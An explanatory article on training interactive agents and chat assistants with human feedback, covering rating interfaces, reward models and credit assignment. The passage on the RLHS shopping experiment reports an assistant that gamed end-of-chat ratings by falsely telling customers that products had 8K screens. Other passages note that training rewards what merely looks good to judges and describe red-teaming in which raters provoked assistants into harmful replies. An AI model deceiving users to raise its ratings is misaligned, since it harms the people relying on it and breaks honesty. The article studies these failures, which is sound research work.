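# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for interactive agents: what it improves and what it costs

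## Why interactive agents are trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer defined. Developers use it mainly for interactive agents, which converse with a person or carry out the person's requests over several steps. Examples include chat assistants, coding agents, and real or simulated robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

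Even trivial requests are hard to score with a program. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an agent to do chores and answer questions in a simulated house. The paper gives the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". A program that scored the response would have to recognise the request however a person phrased it, accept the many ways of fulfilling it, catch failures and ignore the colour of the cup. It would also need a definition of "near", and the right distance presumably depends on the room and whether the speaker is sitting down.

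The team had already had trouble with much simpler checks in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which used scripted tests of skills such as naming colours, lifting objects and counting. The colour test was unreliable because nobody could list every acceptable answer ("light blue", "cyan", "sky blue"). The lifting test needed a minimum height, and it was unclear what that should be for a table. Correcting the counting test afterwards changed scores by up to 30%. The team used these scripts only to measure the agent, but if the scripts had supplied the training signal, the agent would have learned their mistakes.

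Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people recognising good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. For example, a person watching a robot can usually tell at once whether it has put a cup near enough to its target.

### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next word or action. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one complete interaction, such as a conversation or five minutes in the simulated house, and a turn is one message or action by one party within it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. In a video game the reward can be the points, but in the cup example somebody has to supply it.

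A person could supply the agent's reward directly by scoring everything it tries. But reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that much human feedback impractical. In their method, people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The agent then practises at length with the reward model's score as its reward, people judge a sample of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. This method used human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. AI judges and automatic checks can also supply the reward.

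Collecting judgements repeatedly during training matters because a reward model is a poor guide to behaviour unlike anything people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected new judgements and retrained a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic roughly once a week, each time having people judge the newest version.

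DeepMind tried two rounds of training on human judgements for a single task, building towers as instructed by a person. The team collected 55,000 tower-building episodes, had people judge them and trained an improved agent. It then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the process. The agent improved with each round, and after the second it scored higher than people following instructions. This was a proof of concept on one motor task, and the team left open how best to interleave human interaction with training.

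### Why copying people is not enough

A cheaper way to use people is to record them and train the agent to do what they did, which is called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the action the person took at each recorded moment. DeepMind's 2021 agent learned this way from nearly three years of recorded play between human setters and human solvers. People who gave it live instructions rated over 70% of the interactions successful, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers.

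Imitation achieves a lot, but it weights all moments equally. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that the imitation objective gives a moment of doing nothing the same weight as the moment of grasping an object. Players in the 2021 recordings were idle about 69% of the time, so an agent can predict nearly every moment correctly and still miss the one grasp on which the task depends. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in text, where the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. It adds that a model trained to match human writing has to match the bad writing too.

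Recordings also contain no signal for doing better than the people in them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this as a drawback of learning from demonstrations, along with the fact that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. People cannot demonstrate some behaviour at all, even when they can judge it. For example, few people could steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed on its feet.

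Stiennon and colleagues compared models trained on human feedback with models trained to imitate human writing, using summaries of Reddit posts. Paid raters preferred the summaries of a small feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger. Length accounts for some of this, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

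Agents still need to learn by imitation. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the DeepMind team explains why feedback on an untrained agent teaches it almost nothing. If the agent succeeds in one episode out of a thousand, a rater must watch about a thousand episodes before seeing a success, and until then every judgement is the same. A judgement cannot convey more information about the behaviour than its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the judgement is. That limit is one bit per judgement for an agent that succeeds half the time, but about 0.011 bits for one that succeeds once in a thousand episodes. Raters could still rank one failure above another, but the team expected progress from such rankings to stall early and to take a lot of human time. It therefore trained the agent by imitation first and added feedback once the agent succeeded often enough for judgements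 to differ. Chat assistants get a comparable start from their initial training, in which the network learns to continue text that people wrote.

### What interaction adds to the difficulty

Summaries are among the easiest outputs to judge. The rater can see the original post and both candidate summaries, and nothing that happens later changes which one is better. An agent's interactions are harder to judge because the rater can't see everything relevant, and which action is better can depend on what happens later.

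An interactive agent's actions affect what the person asks next, so there is no fixed set of questions on which to judge it. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, apparently without being told to. A weak agent's success rate therefore overstates its ability, and two agents' rates are not strictly comparable. Scores also varied between setters and between sessions with the same setter.

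A reply can also have effects that appear only later in the conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that most RLHF methods treat every task, even a dialogue, as a single turn. The simplest way to do this is to train on only the last reply, with the earlier conversation as context. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. An assistant that drafts a conclusion immediately looks helpful, but the article may well turn out better if the assistant first asks whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone. Rewarding each reply separately does little to encourage such questions, so high rewards for individual replies don't guarantee a good conversation. Wu and colleagues instead rewarded each reply according to how simulated conversations went after it. In a study in which 201 people wrote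 documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their model than with conventionally trained ones, and the work took 10.4% less time.

One remedy is to have people compare whole conversations, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of work on longer exchanges, describes several training methods that optimise whole conversations. The drawback is that a long episode yields only one judgement. DeepMind's raters instead judged individual moments, which gives more feedback. But the team warns in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* that an agent trained this way may become short-sighted, avoiding a step that raters usually mark as a setback even when that step is the only way to the goal.

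Some effects appear only after the episode ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings given at the end of the conversation, before customers had found out whether their purchase was any good. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case the assistant claimed that two products had 8K screens when neither did. A language model played the customers and judges during training, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure arises than of how often it would happen to real shoppers.

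Interactive situations are also hard to replay. To compare two summaries, a developer can give the model the same post twice, but in DeepMind's house the rooms, the objects and the setter's wishes differ from one episode to the next. The team likens comparing two episodes to comparing apples and oranges. Restoring the same starting position helps only briefly, because long interactions soon diverge, and with a physical robot somebody would also have to put everything back. Chat is easier to replay because a program can copy the text so far exactly. Bai and colleagues showed people two possible replies at each stage of a live conversation and had them pick one. That choice shows only which reply looks better at that point, and the same person cannot go through both continuations with a fresh mind.

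Finally, the judge often sees only part of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the system consulted. Coding agents likewise do much of their work in the background. The judge has to guess at the rest, so training favours behaviour that looks good given what the judge can see. The problem was milder for DeepMind's household agent, because raters watched video from the agent's own viewpoint. Showing the judge everything would not help much with an agent that runs thousands of commands, since nobody has time to read it all.

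### From live scoring to chat assistants

People were rewarding software agents by hand well before the approach was applied to language models. Researchers had taught tricks to robotic and simulated dogs with a version of clicker training, and an agent called Cobot had learned from the rewards people gave it in LambdaMOO, an online social world. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) added a learned model of the trainer. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent fits a model to those signals and picks the action that the model predicts the person will like most. It does not consider later rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account.

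Knox and Stone tested the method on the puzzle game Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The fastest-learning of the self-taught programs they compared took 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the human-trained agents peaked far below the best self-taught program, which cleared over 580,000 lines after 3,000 games. The method's advantages were that agents learned quickly and that judging a game of Tetris takes less skill than playing it well.

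TAMER's trainers had to keep up with the agent as it played. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF more directly to work in 2011 that replaced numerical scores with preferences between behaviours. Christiano and colleagues applied that idea to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, typically spending three to five seconds on each pair, while the agent continued training. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made those comparisons themselves but used contractors for most of the standard robotics tasks.

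Developers next applied the method to language models. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace it from early experiments in 2019 through summarisation and general question answering to chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They see a risk in this because conversation has no clear definition of success, unlike the control problems from which developers took the mathematics largely unchanged.

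DeepMind was slower to use RLHF for its household agent. The team recorded pairs of people playing in a simulated playroom for its 2020 paper, extended the setting to a house with several rooms in 2021, and trained by imitation both times. It added human judgements only in 2022. By then, language models were usually trained on side-by-side comparisons of two outputs, but this method suited the house badly for the reasons above. The team instead asked raters to mark moments of progress and setback within a single recorded episode, so they didn't have to choose between two episodes with little in common.

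## How people's judgements are collected

A reward model is trained only on what raters record, so developers have to decide what raters see and what question they answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers usually train on comparisons between replies and keep scores for individual replies, for example from 1 to 5, as supplementary information. A comparison shows only that one reply is better than another, and both may be wrong.

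### Choosing between two replies

For Anthropic's 2022 chat assistant, Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk with the model about any task it could do in text. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Workers answered on an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Their instructions were to choose a point near the middle if the replies were about equally good or bad. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

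The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but they gave detailed guidance on honesty. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers call a reply of $317 terrible, because the assistant has no internet access and can't know the price. A good reply admits this and gives a rough estimate. They also told workers to distrust web links, which the assistant often invented. Workers still often preferred replies with broken links, although they could have checked a link with one click. The interface let them choose the better reply without checking any facts first.

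A second version of the interface collected data on harmful behaviour. Workers tried to provoke the assistant, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of its two replies. Each conversation continued from that reply, so these conversations got worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations got better. The data therefore presumably contained few examples of an assistant handling a hostile user well over several turns. Bai and colleagues used this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but came to believe that doing so had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers pick the better reply instead. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

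Free conversation also made it hard to check how carefully people were judging. Researchers normally give every rater a few items whose right answers they have already agreed on, and see who gets them wrong. That doesn't work well when every worker is having a different conversation. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's choices, but workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because replies to difficult questions were harder to tell apart. The team ended up spot-checking the workers' own writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges.

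In this set-up, the person who makes the request also judges the reply. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should judge it, because people may favour replies that agree with them. But a live conversation cannot continue until someone has picked a reply, so the second person would have to be available throughout.

### Checking replies against written rules

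DeepMind separated the roles of user and rater when it trained Sparrow, a chat assistant that answered factual questions and could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters read an unfinished conversation and choose the best of several continuations. A model wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, and raters chose among options for each. Raters were not judging replies to their own requests, but there was also no real user whose wishes could determine which answer was good.

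Sparrow's raters also had to check facts before stating a preference. They compared four replies, two of which came with a passage that the assistant had found on the web. Before seeing the replies, the rater said whether the assistant ought to search for evidence. The rater then said whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with a passage, whether the passage supported it. Finally, the rater chose the best reply. Raters are presumably less likely to reward a claim if they have just recorded that the passage doesn't support it.

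In a separate task, raters saw one rule, tried to steer the conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers wrote 23 rules, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Others barred Sparrow from pretending to have a human identity or claiming to have done something in the real world. The rules were short and self-contained because raters got a different one for each conversation.

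This approach finds failures that rarely occur in ordinary use. The untrained assistant seldom produced harmful language unless provoked, so raters would have wasted most of their time waiting for examples. The approach also identifies what is wrong with a reply, whereas when an Anthropic worker picked the more harmful of two replies, the record didn't show whether the problem was an insult, a stereotype or dangerous advice.

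The written rules still left gaps. Training did not make Sparrow more resistant to provocation on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- They had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being.
- Sparrow often found web pages that convincingly backed up medical advice or even a stereotype, so a reply could pass the evidence check and still break a rule.
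- Many of the people choosing between replies had never done the rule-breaking task, and may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

Sparrow's raters practised on five to ten tutorial tasks with explained answers. When raters chose between replies or rated rules, the team kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. The researchers wrote the examples in these checks so that the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the task.

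### Marking moments in a recording

Both chat procedures show a rater several continuations of the same conversation, but free-form episodes in DeepMind's simulated house had too little in common to be compared this way. If a rater preferred an episode where the setter wanted a duck on a shelf to one where the setter wanted a row of yellow fruit, the agent might have been more skilful, or the duck might have been easier to find or the instruction clearer. A reward model trained on such comparisons could easily learn which requests tend to go well instead of which behaviour makes them go well.

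Video comparisons are practical when the task stays the same. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared clips of a simulated robot pressing a button or opening a door. They read a description of the task, watched two clips of that task side by side and picked one, with no option for a tie. Each person made 50 comparisons per task.

DeepMind's marks also compare moments that are mostly alike. When a rater marks the agent's picking up the duck as positive, the team treats this as a preference for the moment after the pick-up over the moment before it. The team treats a negative mark as the opposite preference. The room, the setter and usually the instruction are the same at both moments, so the difference between them is mostly the agent's doing.

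*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the interface raters used to judge recorded episodes. A rater saw the video from the solver's viewpoint, together with the dialogue, and moved the mouse left or right to scan backwards or forwards. The rater clicked on the moments that mattered and labelled each one positive or negative. Raters were told to mark a moment positive when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and negative when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

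The instructions illustrated this with a request to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earned a positive mark. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room, putting the duck somewhere else, knocking things over and saying random words each earned a negative one.

When the instruction involved dialogue, raters marked everything the solver said. If the setter asked whether there was a purple rocket in the room, and there was one, raters marked "yes" as positive and "no" as negative. Relevant questions also counted as progress. If the setter asked for "the ball" to go in a box, the solver could earn a positive mark by asking whether that meant the white ball or the red one, and the rater could give that mark without waiting to see how the episode ended.

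The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 marks per five-minute episode. Most episodes had a single rater. The recordings included people instructing the agent and people instructing other people, who mostly behaved well for long stretches. In some episodes the person giving instructions chose the tasks freely, and in others a prompt suggested a type of request, such as asking the other player to hand something over.

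The method gives every mark equal importance, so entering the right room counts as much as finishing the job. The rater also has to recognise progress when it happens, which is harder than the duck example suggests. If the duck is in the kitchen, the agent has to go there first, but a rater who followed the examples literally would mark the trip as a mistake because the kitchen isn't the bedroom. Marks like that would produce the short-sighted agent that the team warned about.

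### Taking over from the agent

DeepMind added a second person, the co-pilot, to some episodes to collect demonstrations of how to complete tasks the agent failed. A negative mark for dropping a duck, for example, doesn't show the agent how to hold on to it. While a setter gave instructions, the co-pilot watched from the agent's viewpoint. If the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took control, completed the task and handed control back.

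During a takeover, the software ignored the agent's choices and fed the agent the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own. This kept the agent's memory consistent with what had happened, so it could continue afterwards. The recording also showed who was in control at each moment. Each takeover therefore identified a failure and demonstrated how to recover from a situation that the agent had handled badly. Ordinary recordings contain few such situations, because competent people seldom get into them. Raters also marked the co-pilot episodes, and the team used the takeovers to find difficult scenarios for testing.

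Corrections are not always good demonstrations, though. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and stepped in when they saw fit, usually when progress stalled. The researchers estimated that the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. All eight people were also less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating a task. The researchers concluded that the robot should treat corrections as loose guidance rather than simply copy them.

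The handover itself can cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot change posture abruptly and perform worse afterwards. This was probably less of a problem in DeepMind's house, where the co-pilot moved the same simulated body with the same controls as any human solver.

Rewriting a reply is the chat equivalent of taking over. Late in Anthropic's data collection, Bai and colleagues let some workers edit one of the two replies, and recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. Edits affected less than 10% of the data from that stage. An edit shows what a better reply would look like, but writing one takes more skill than choosing between two replies.

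### Judging each turn and the whole conversation

Most of these procedures collect judgements on one reply or one moment at a time. Having people judge the same conversations both one reply at a time and as a whole helps show what this leaves out. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *INTERMT* for conversations that mix text and images, such as illustrated tutorials and requests to revise a design. Language models with image tools wrote both sides of about 52,600 conversations, starting from 15,604 opening questions, and 42% of the conversations had five or more turns. People then gave 32,459 sets of preference judgements.

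The annotators first scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities: whether the text matched the images, whether the images looked natural, whether the reply fitted what came before, and whether the writing was clear. They also compared turns from two conversations and chose the better one. They then scored each whole conversation on five further qualities, including whether the assistant remembered earlier requests, finished the task and took the important steps in a sensible order, and said which of the two conversations was better overall. A separate team reviewed the work and sent back annotations with low consistency, and the researchers audited 20% of the data themselves.

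The guidelines give the example of an assistant teaching someone to draw a cat. The learner should sketch the outline, refine the face, adjust the proportions and then add colour. A message about colouring might be clearly written and well illustrated, but it is no use to someone who hasn't drawn the outline yet. Chen and colleagues saw in their data that conversations whose individual replies scored well could still drift from what the user wanted and miss key steps.

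Even so, judgements of individual turns were more useful for training. Models trained on turn-level preferences predicted people's judgements better than models trained directly on preferences between whole conversations. One likely reason is that a judgement of a long conversation doesn't show which messages led to it. However, what a model learned from whole conversations carried over to single turns more easily than the reverse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people's overall preferences being more stable than their reactions to a particular message. This is a reason to collect both kinds of judgement if the budget allows.

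Models wrote the users' messages in this dataset, so annotators had to infer what each user wanted and could not ask. The guidelines also treated some questions as ungradable, including highly subjective ones and those beyond the annotator's knowledge, such as advanced coding or finance. Excluding these avoids random guesses, but leaves few judgements on the questions where an assistant's mistakes are hardest to spot.

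### Which procedure suits which agent

Comparisons are usually the best choice if a developer can put two versions of an agent in the same situation. This is possible even with physical robots if somebody rearranges the scene. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes chose their own tasks and surroundings, but always tested two robot policies without knowing which was which. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that they ran the two policies one after the other under matched conditions and made 612 comparisons in total. These ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. But DeepMind collected marks on about 600 times as many episodes to train its reward model, and resetting a real room that often would be a huge job.

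If the situation is easy to reproduce, raters can also compare more than two behaviours at once. In the user study of *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and made fewer errors, when they compared groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Group comparisons also produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, although the experts found pairs easier to use.

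How judgements are best collected also depends on the length of the episode. People can watch a short recording from start to finish and judge it as a whole. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people each worked through ten situations, rating how agents responded after doing harm on a computer, such as sending a spam email. The researchers recruited only people who said they had programming skills, because raters need to follow what the agent is doing to judge whether it is repairing the damage. In longer episodes, marks or turn-by-turn judgements show where things went right or wrong, and a judgement of the whole episode can catch what they miss. Takeovers are worth adding if the agent keeps failing in ways that people know how to fix, but somebody has to watch the agent while it works.

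Marks and comparisons don't help much if the judge can't yet see how things turned out, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. They therefore had the simulated customer choose a product, used a language model to simulate what happened next, including whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, and then had the customer rate the assistant. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together during training, and the benefit finished above zero. A study with human participants also found that the method improved both.

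The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, but they must not depend on what the assistant told the customer. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making a false claim, but the claim doesn't affect a simulation that never receives it. For some agents, the developer can show the judge a real outcome instead. For example, a user can run a program written by a coding agent before giving a rating.

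## How judgements become a reward

A reward model turns raters' comparisons and marks into a numerical score for new behaviour. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every option has a hidden positive strength. A judge picks option A over option B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength, so if A is three times as strong as B, the judge picks A 75% of the time. A neural network's output can be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as an exponential, exp(U). Here U is the option's utility, which can be any number:

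P(A preferred to B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(U(A)) gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))) = σ(U(A) − U(B))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the utilities are equal, 0.71 when A's utility is 0.9 higher, and 0.95 when A's utility is 3 higher.

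Nobody can observe the utilities, so the network has to estimate them from raters' choices. Developers adjust the network until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, called the loss. For one comparison it is:

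loss = −ln σ(U(chosen) − U(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both options the same utility. It falls to 0.34 if the network gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.71, and rises to 1.24 if it gave that choice only 0.29. Each training step raises the utility of the rater's choice relative to the other option, in proportion to the probability the network gave the other option. Pairs the network already predicts well therefore change it very little.

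For a chat assistant, the reward model is normally a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the reply into a single score. Lambert reports that developers usually train the reward model on the comparisons only once, because it overfits if they repeat them.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 5 to every score would leave each predicted choice the same, so a score of 2 doesn't show that a reply is good. The size of a difference reflects how reliably raters choose one option, and they may choose it reliably even if it is only slightly better. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whether they think A is much better or only slightly better. If they split evenly, the difference is zero, however strongly each side feels.

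Raters also make plain mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their work on robots and video games by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 0.95, which stops a few careless answers from greatly affecting the network.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put options in the right order. They propose ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative to Bradley-Terry models, and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished replies, but an agent sometimes has to choose between a safe action and a gamble, and that choice also depends on how much better the best outcome is than a middling one.

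### Comparing moments of one episode

DeepMind adapted the formula to its household agent by treating two moments of the same episode as the two options. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. The utility U(t) depends on all the images and dialogue up to time t, so a duck on a shelf can have a high utility after one instruction and a low utility after another.

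The formula in the paper's main text has confusing signs, but the pseudocode in the appendix is clear. The training program takes a recorded episode and goes through every pair of an earlier time t1 and a later time t2. It chooses the loss according to the marks that raters placed between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −ln σ(U(t2) − U(t1)). Reducing this loss raises the later utility relative to the earlier one.
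- If all the marks are negative, the loss is −ln σ(U(t1) − U(t2)), which lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one.
- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (U(t2) − U(t1))², which keeps the utility level. The constant C sets how heavily these pairs count.
- If there are both positive and negative marks, the program skips the pair.

Skipping the mixed pairs makes sense because the marks don't record how large each change was. If the solver picked up the right object and then dropped it, the marks don't show whether it ended up better off than when it started.

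The loss for unmarked pairs treats the absence of a mark as a judgement that nothing changed. This concentrates the reward on events that raters noticed. But if a rater overlooks a mistake, the model learns that the mistake made no difference, and most episodes had no second rater who might have caught it.

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, including a memory for earlier parts of the episode, plus an extra output for the utility. The team started it from the imitation-trained agent's weights and trained it on two further tasks, weighted equally with the comparisons. These were predicting what human solvers did in the recordings and telling whether an image and a piece of language came from the same episode. The team included the second task to help the model generalise, and found that both tasks helped the reward model.

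The team also created examples of bad behaviour. With a probability of 0.33 per episode, it either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced something the solver said with an unrelated remark. Fetching a duck, for instance, is nearly always wrong if the setter asked how many chairs there are. Without such examples, a reward model might learn that picking things up is usually good, whatever the setter asked for.

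The rewards looked sensible in recordings held out of training. In one episode, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, and the reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, and the reward became negative, though less so for plausible answers than for incoherent ones. These individual examples don't show how often the model agrees with raters.

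### From utility to reward

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward(t) = U(t+1) − U(t)

Suppose a setter asks the agent to put a duck on a shelf. The utility starts at 0.2, rises to 1.1 when the agent picks up the duck, falls to 0.4 when it drops the duck, and rises to 1.9 when it puts the duck on the shelf. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows the reward for each event, the probability the model assigns to the rater's mark, and the resulting loss.

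| Event | Utility before | Utility after | Rater's mark | Probability of that mark | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the duck | 0.2 | 1.1 | Positive | 0.71 | 0.34 | +0.9 |
| Drops it | 1.1 | 0.4 | Negative | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.7 |
| Puts it on the shelf | 0.4 | 1.9 | Positive | 0.82 | 0.20 | +1.5 |

The rewards add up to 1.7, which is the final utility minus the initial one. Every utility in between cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once. The agent therefore can't build up reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, since each drop loses as much reward as the next pick-up gains.

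The four moments in this example form six pairs, but only the three pairs in the table contribute to the loss. The program skips the other three because each has both a positive and a negative mark between its two moments. This episode therefore provides no direct comparison between a duck on the shelf and a duck in the agent's hand. The model has to learn that comparison from episodes in which the solver placed the duck without dropping it first.

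In practice, the team discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step. If the three events happen in consecutive steps, the total becomes 0.9 − 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.96² × 1.5, or about 1.61. The utilities in between no longer cancel out, so the total depends on the route as well as the end points, and discounting favours reaching a good state quickly. An agent that picked up the duck and placed it in the next step would get about 1.67, although both routes are worth 1.7 without the discount.

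The team also tried having the network predict the marks directly. At each time step, it estimated the probabilities of a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. During the agent's training, the program sampled one of these outcomes from the estimated probabilities and gave a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively. This agent did better than the one trained by imitation but significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility.

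One possible reason is that the random draws added noise. Timing may also have mattered. The network can predict a mark exactly only if it predicts when the rater will click, whereas a slightly late click doesn't change the result of comparing moments well before and well after the event. Rewards of 1 and −1 also don't have to cancel when the agent returns to an earlier situation, so the agent could gain reward by repeating a step.

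### When a necessary step looks like a setback

If raters mark a necessary step as a mistake, the agent may avoid that step, depending on the sizes of the rewards. For example, an agent that has to put a duck on a full shelf may not clear a space for it if it loses reward for doing so.

The reward for placing the duck may still outweigh the loss, but discounting makes this less likely. Suppose clearing the space reduces the reward by 0.7 and placing the duck adds 1.5. If the agent can place the duck 18 steps later, that 1.5 is worth about 0.72 when the agent decides, so it gains slightly by going ahead. At 19 steps it is worth 0.69, and the agent is better off leaving the shelf alone.

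The final reward also isn't necessarily large, because all marks count equally. The team suggests solving this by modelling people's judgements of longer stretches of interaction, although these would be scarcer.

Another option is to give each step some credit for improvements that follow soon after it. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* for agents that search the web for answers. Their method doesn't use human judgements, because the training questions have known answers. At each point, a fixed language model calculates how probable the right answer is, given what the agent has found so far. The value of that point rises as the right answer becomes more probable, and the reward for an action is the change in value. An action that halves the remaining gap earns ln 2, or about 0.69. A search that turns up nothing new earns nothing, so the agent can't collect reward by searching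 repeatedly.

However, a useful search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes probable only when the agent opens the right one. Tao and colleagues therefore base an action's credit on a weighted average of the changes in value at that step and the next few. This gives the search some of the credit for what the agent finds on the page, but the credits no longer add up exactly to the difference between the final and initial values.

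Training with this method raised one small model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, from 7.2 to 35.6. The starting score was measured before any of this training, so the rise doesn't show how much the step-by-step credit contributed. Looking ahead helps only if the improvement comes within the next few steps. Most requests in DeepMind's house have no known answer from which to calculate progress.

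### Scoring turns and whole conversations

Developers of conversational agents have to decide whether to score each turn or the whole exchange. A single score at the end is simple and lets the agent reach a good result in any way. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) starts from such a score for agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. A program checks the final state of a database or simulated world and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

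The paper calls the final score "temporally flat" because it gives the same credit to a helpful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake. The agent also learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task if the attempts all succeed or all fail. The researchers kept the final score but added credit for separate stretches of the conversation, based on how a simulated user reacted.

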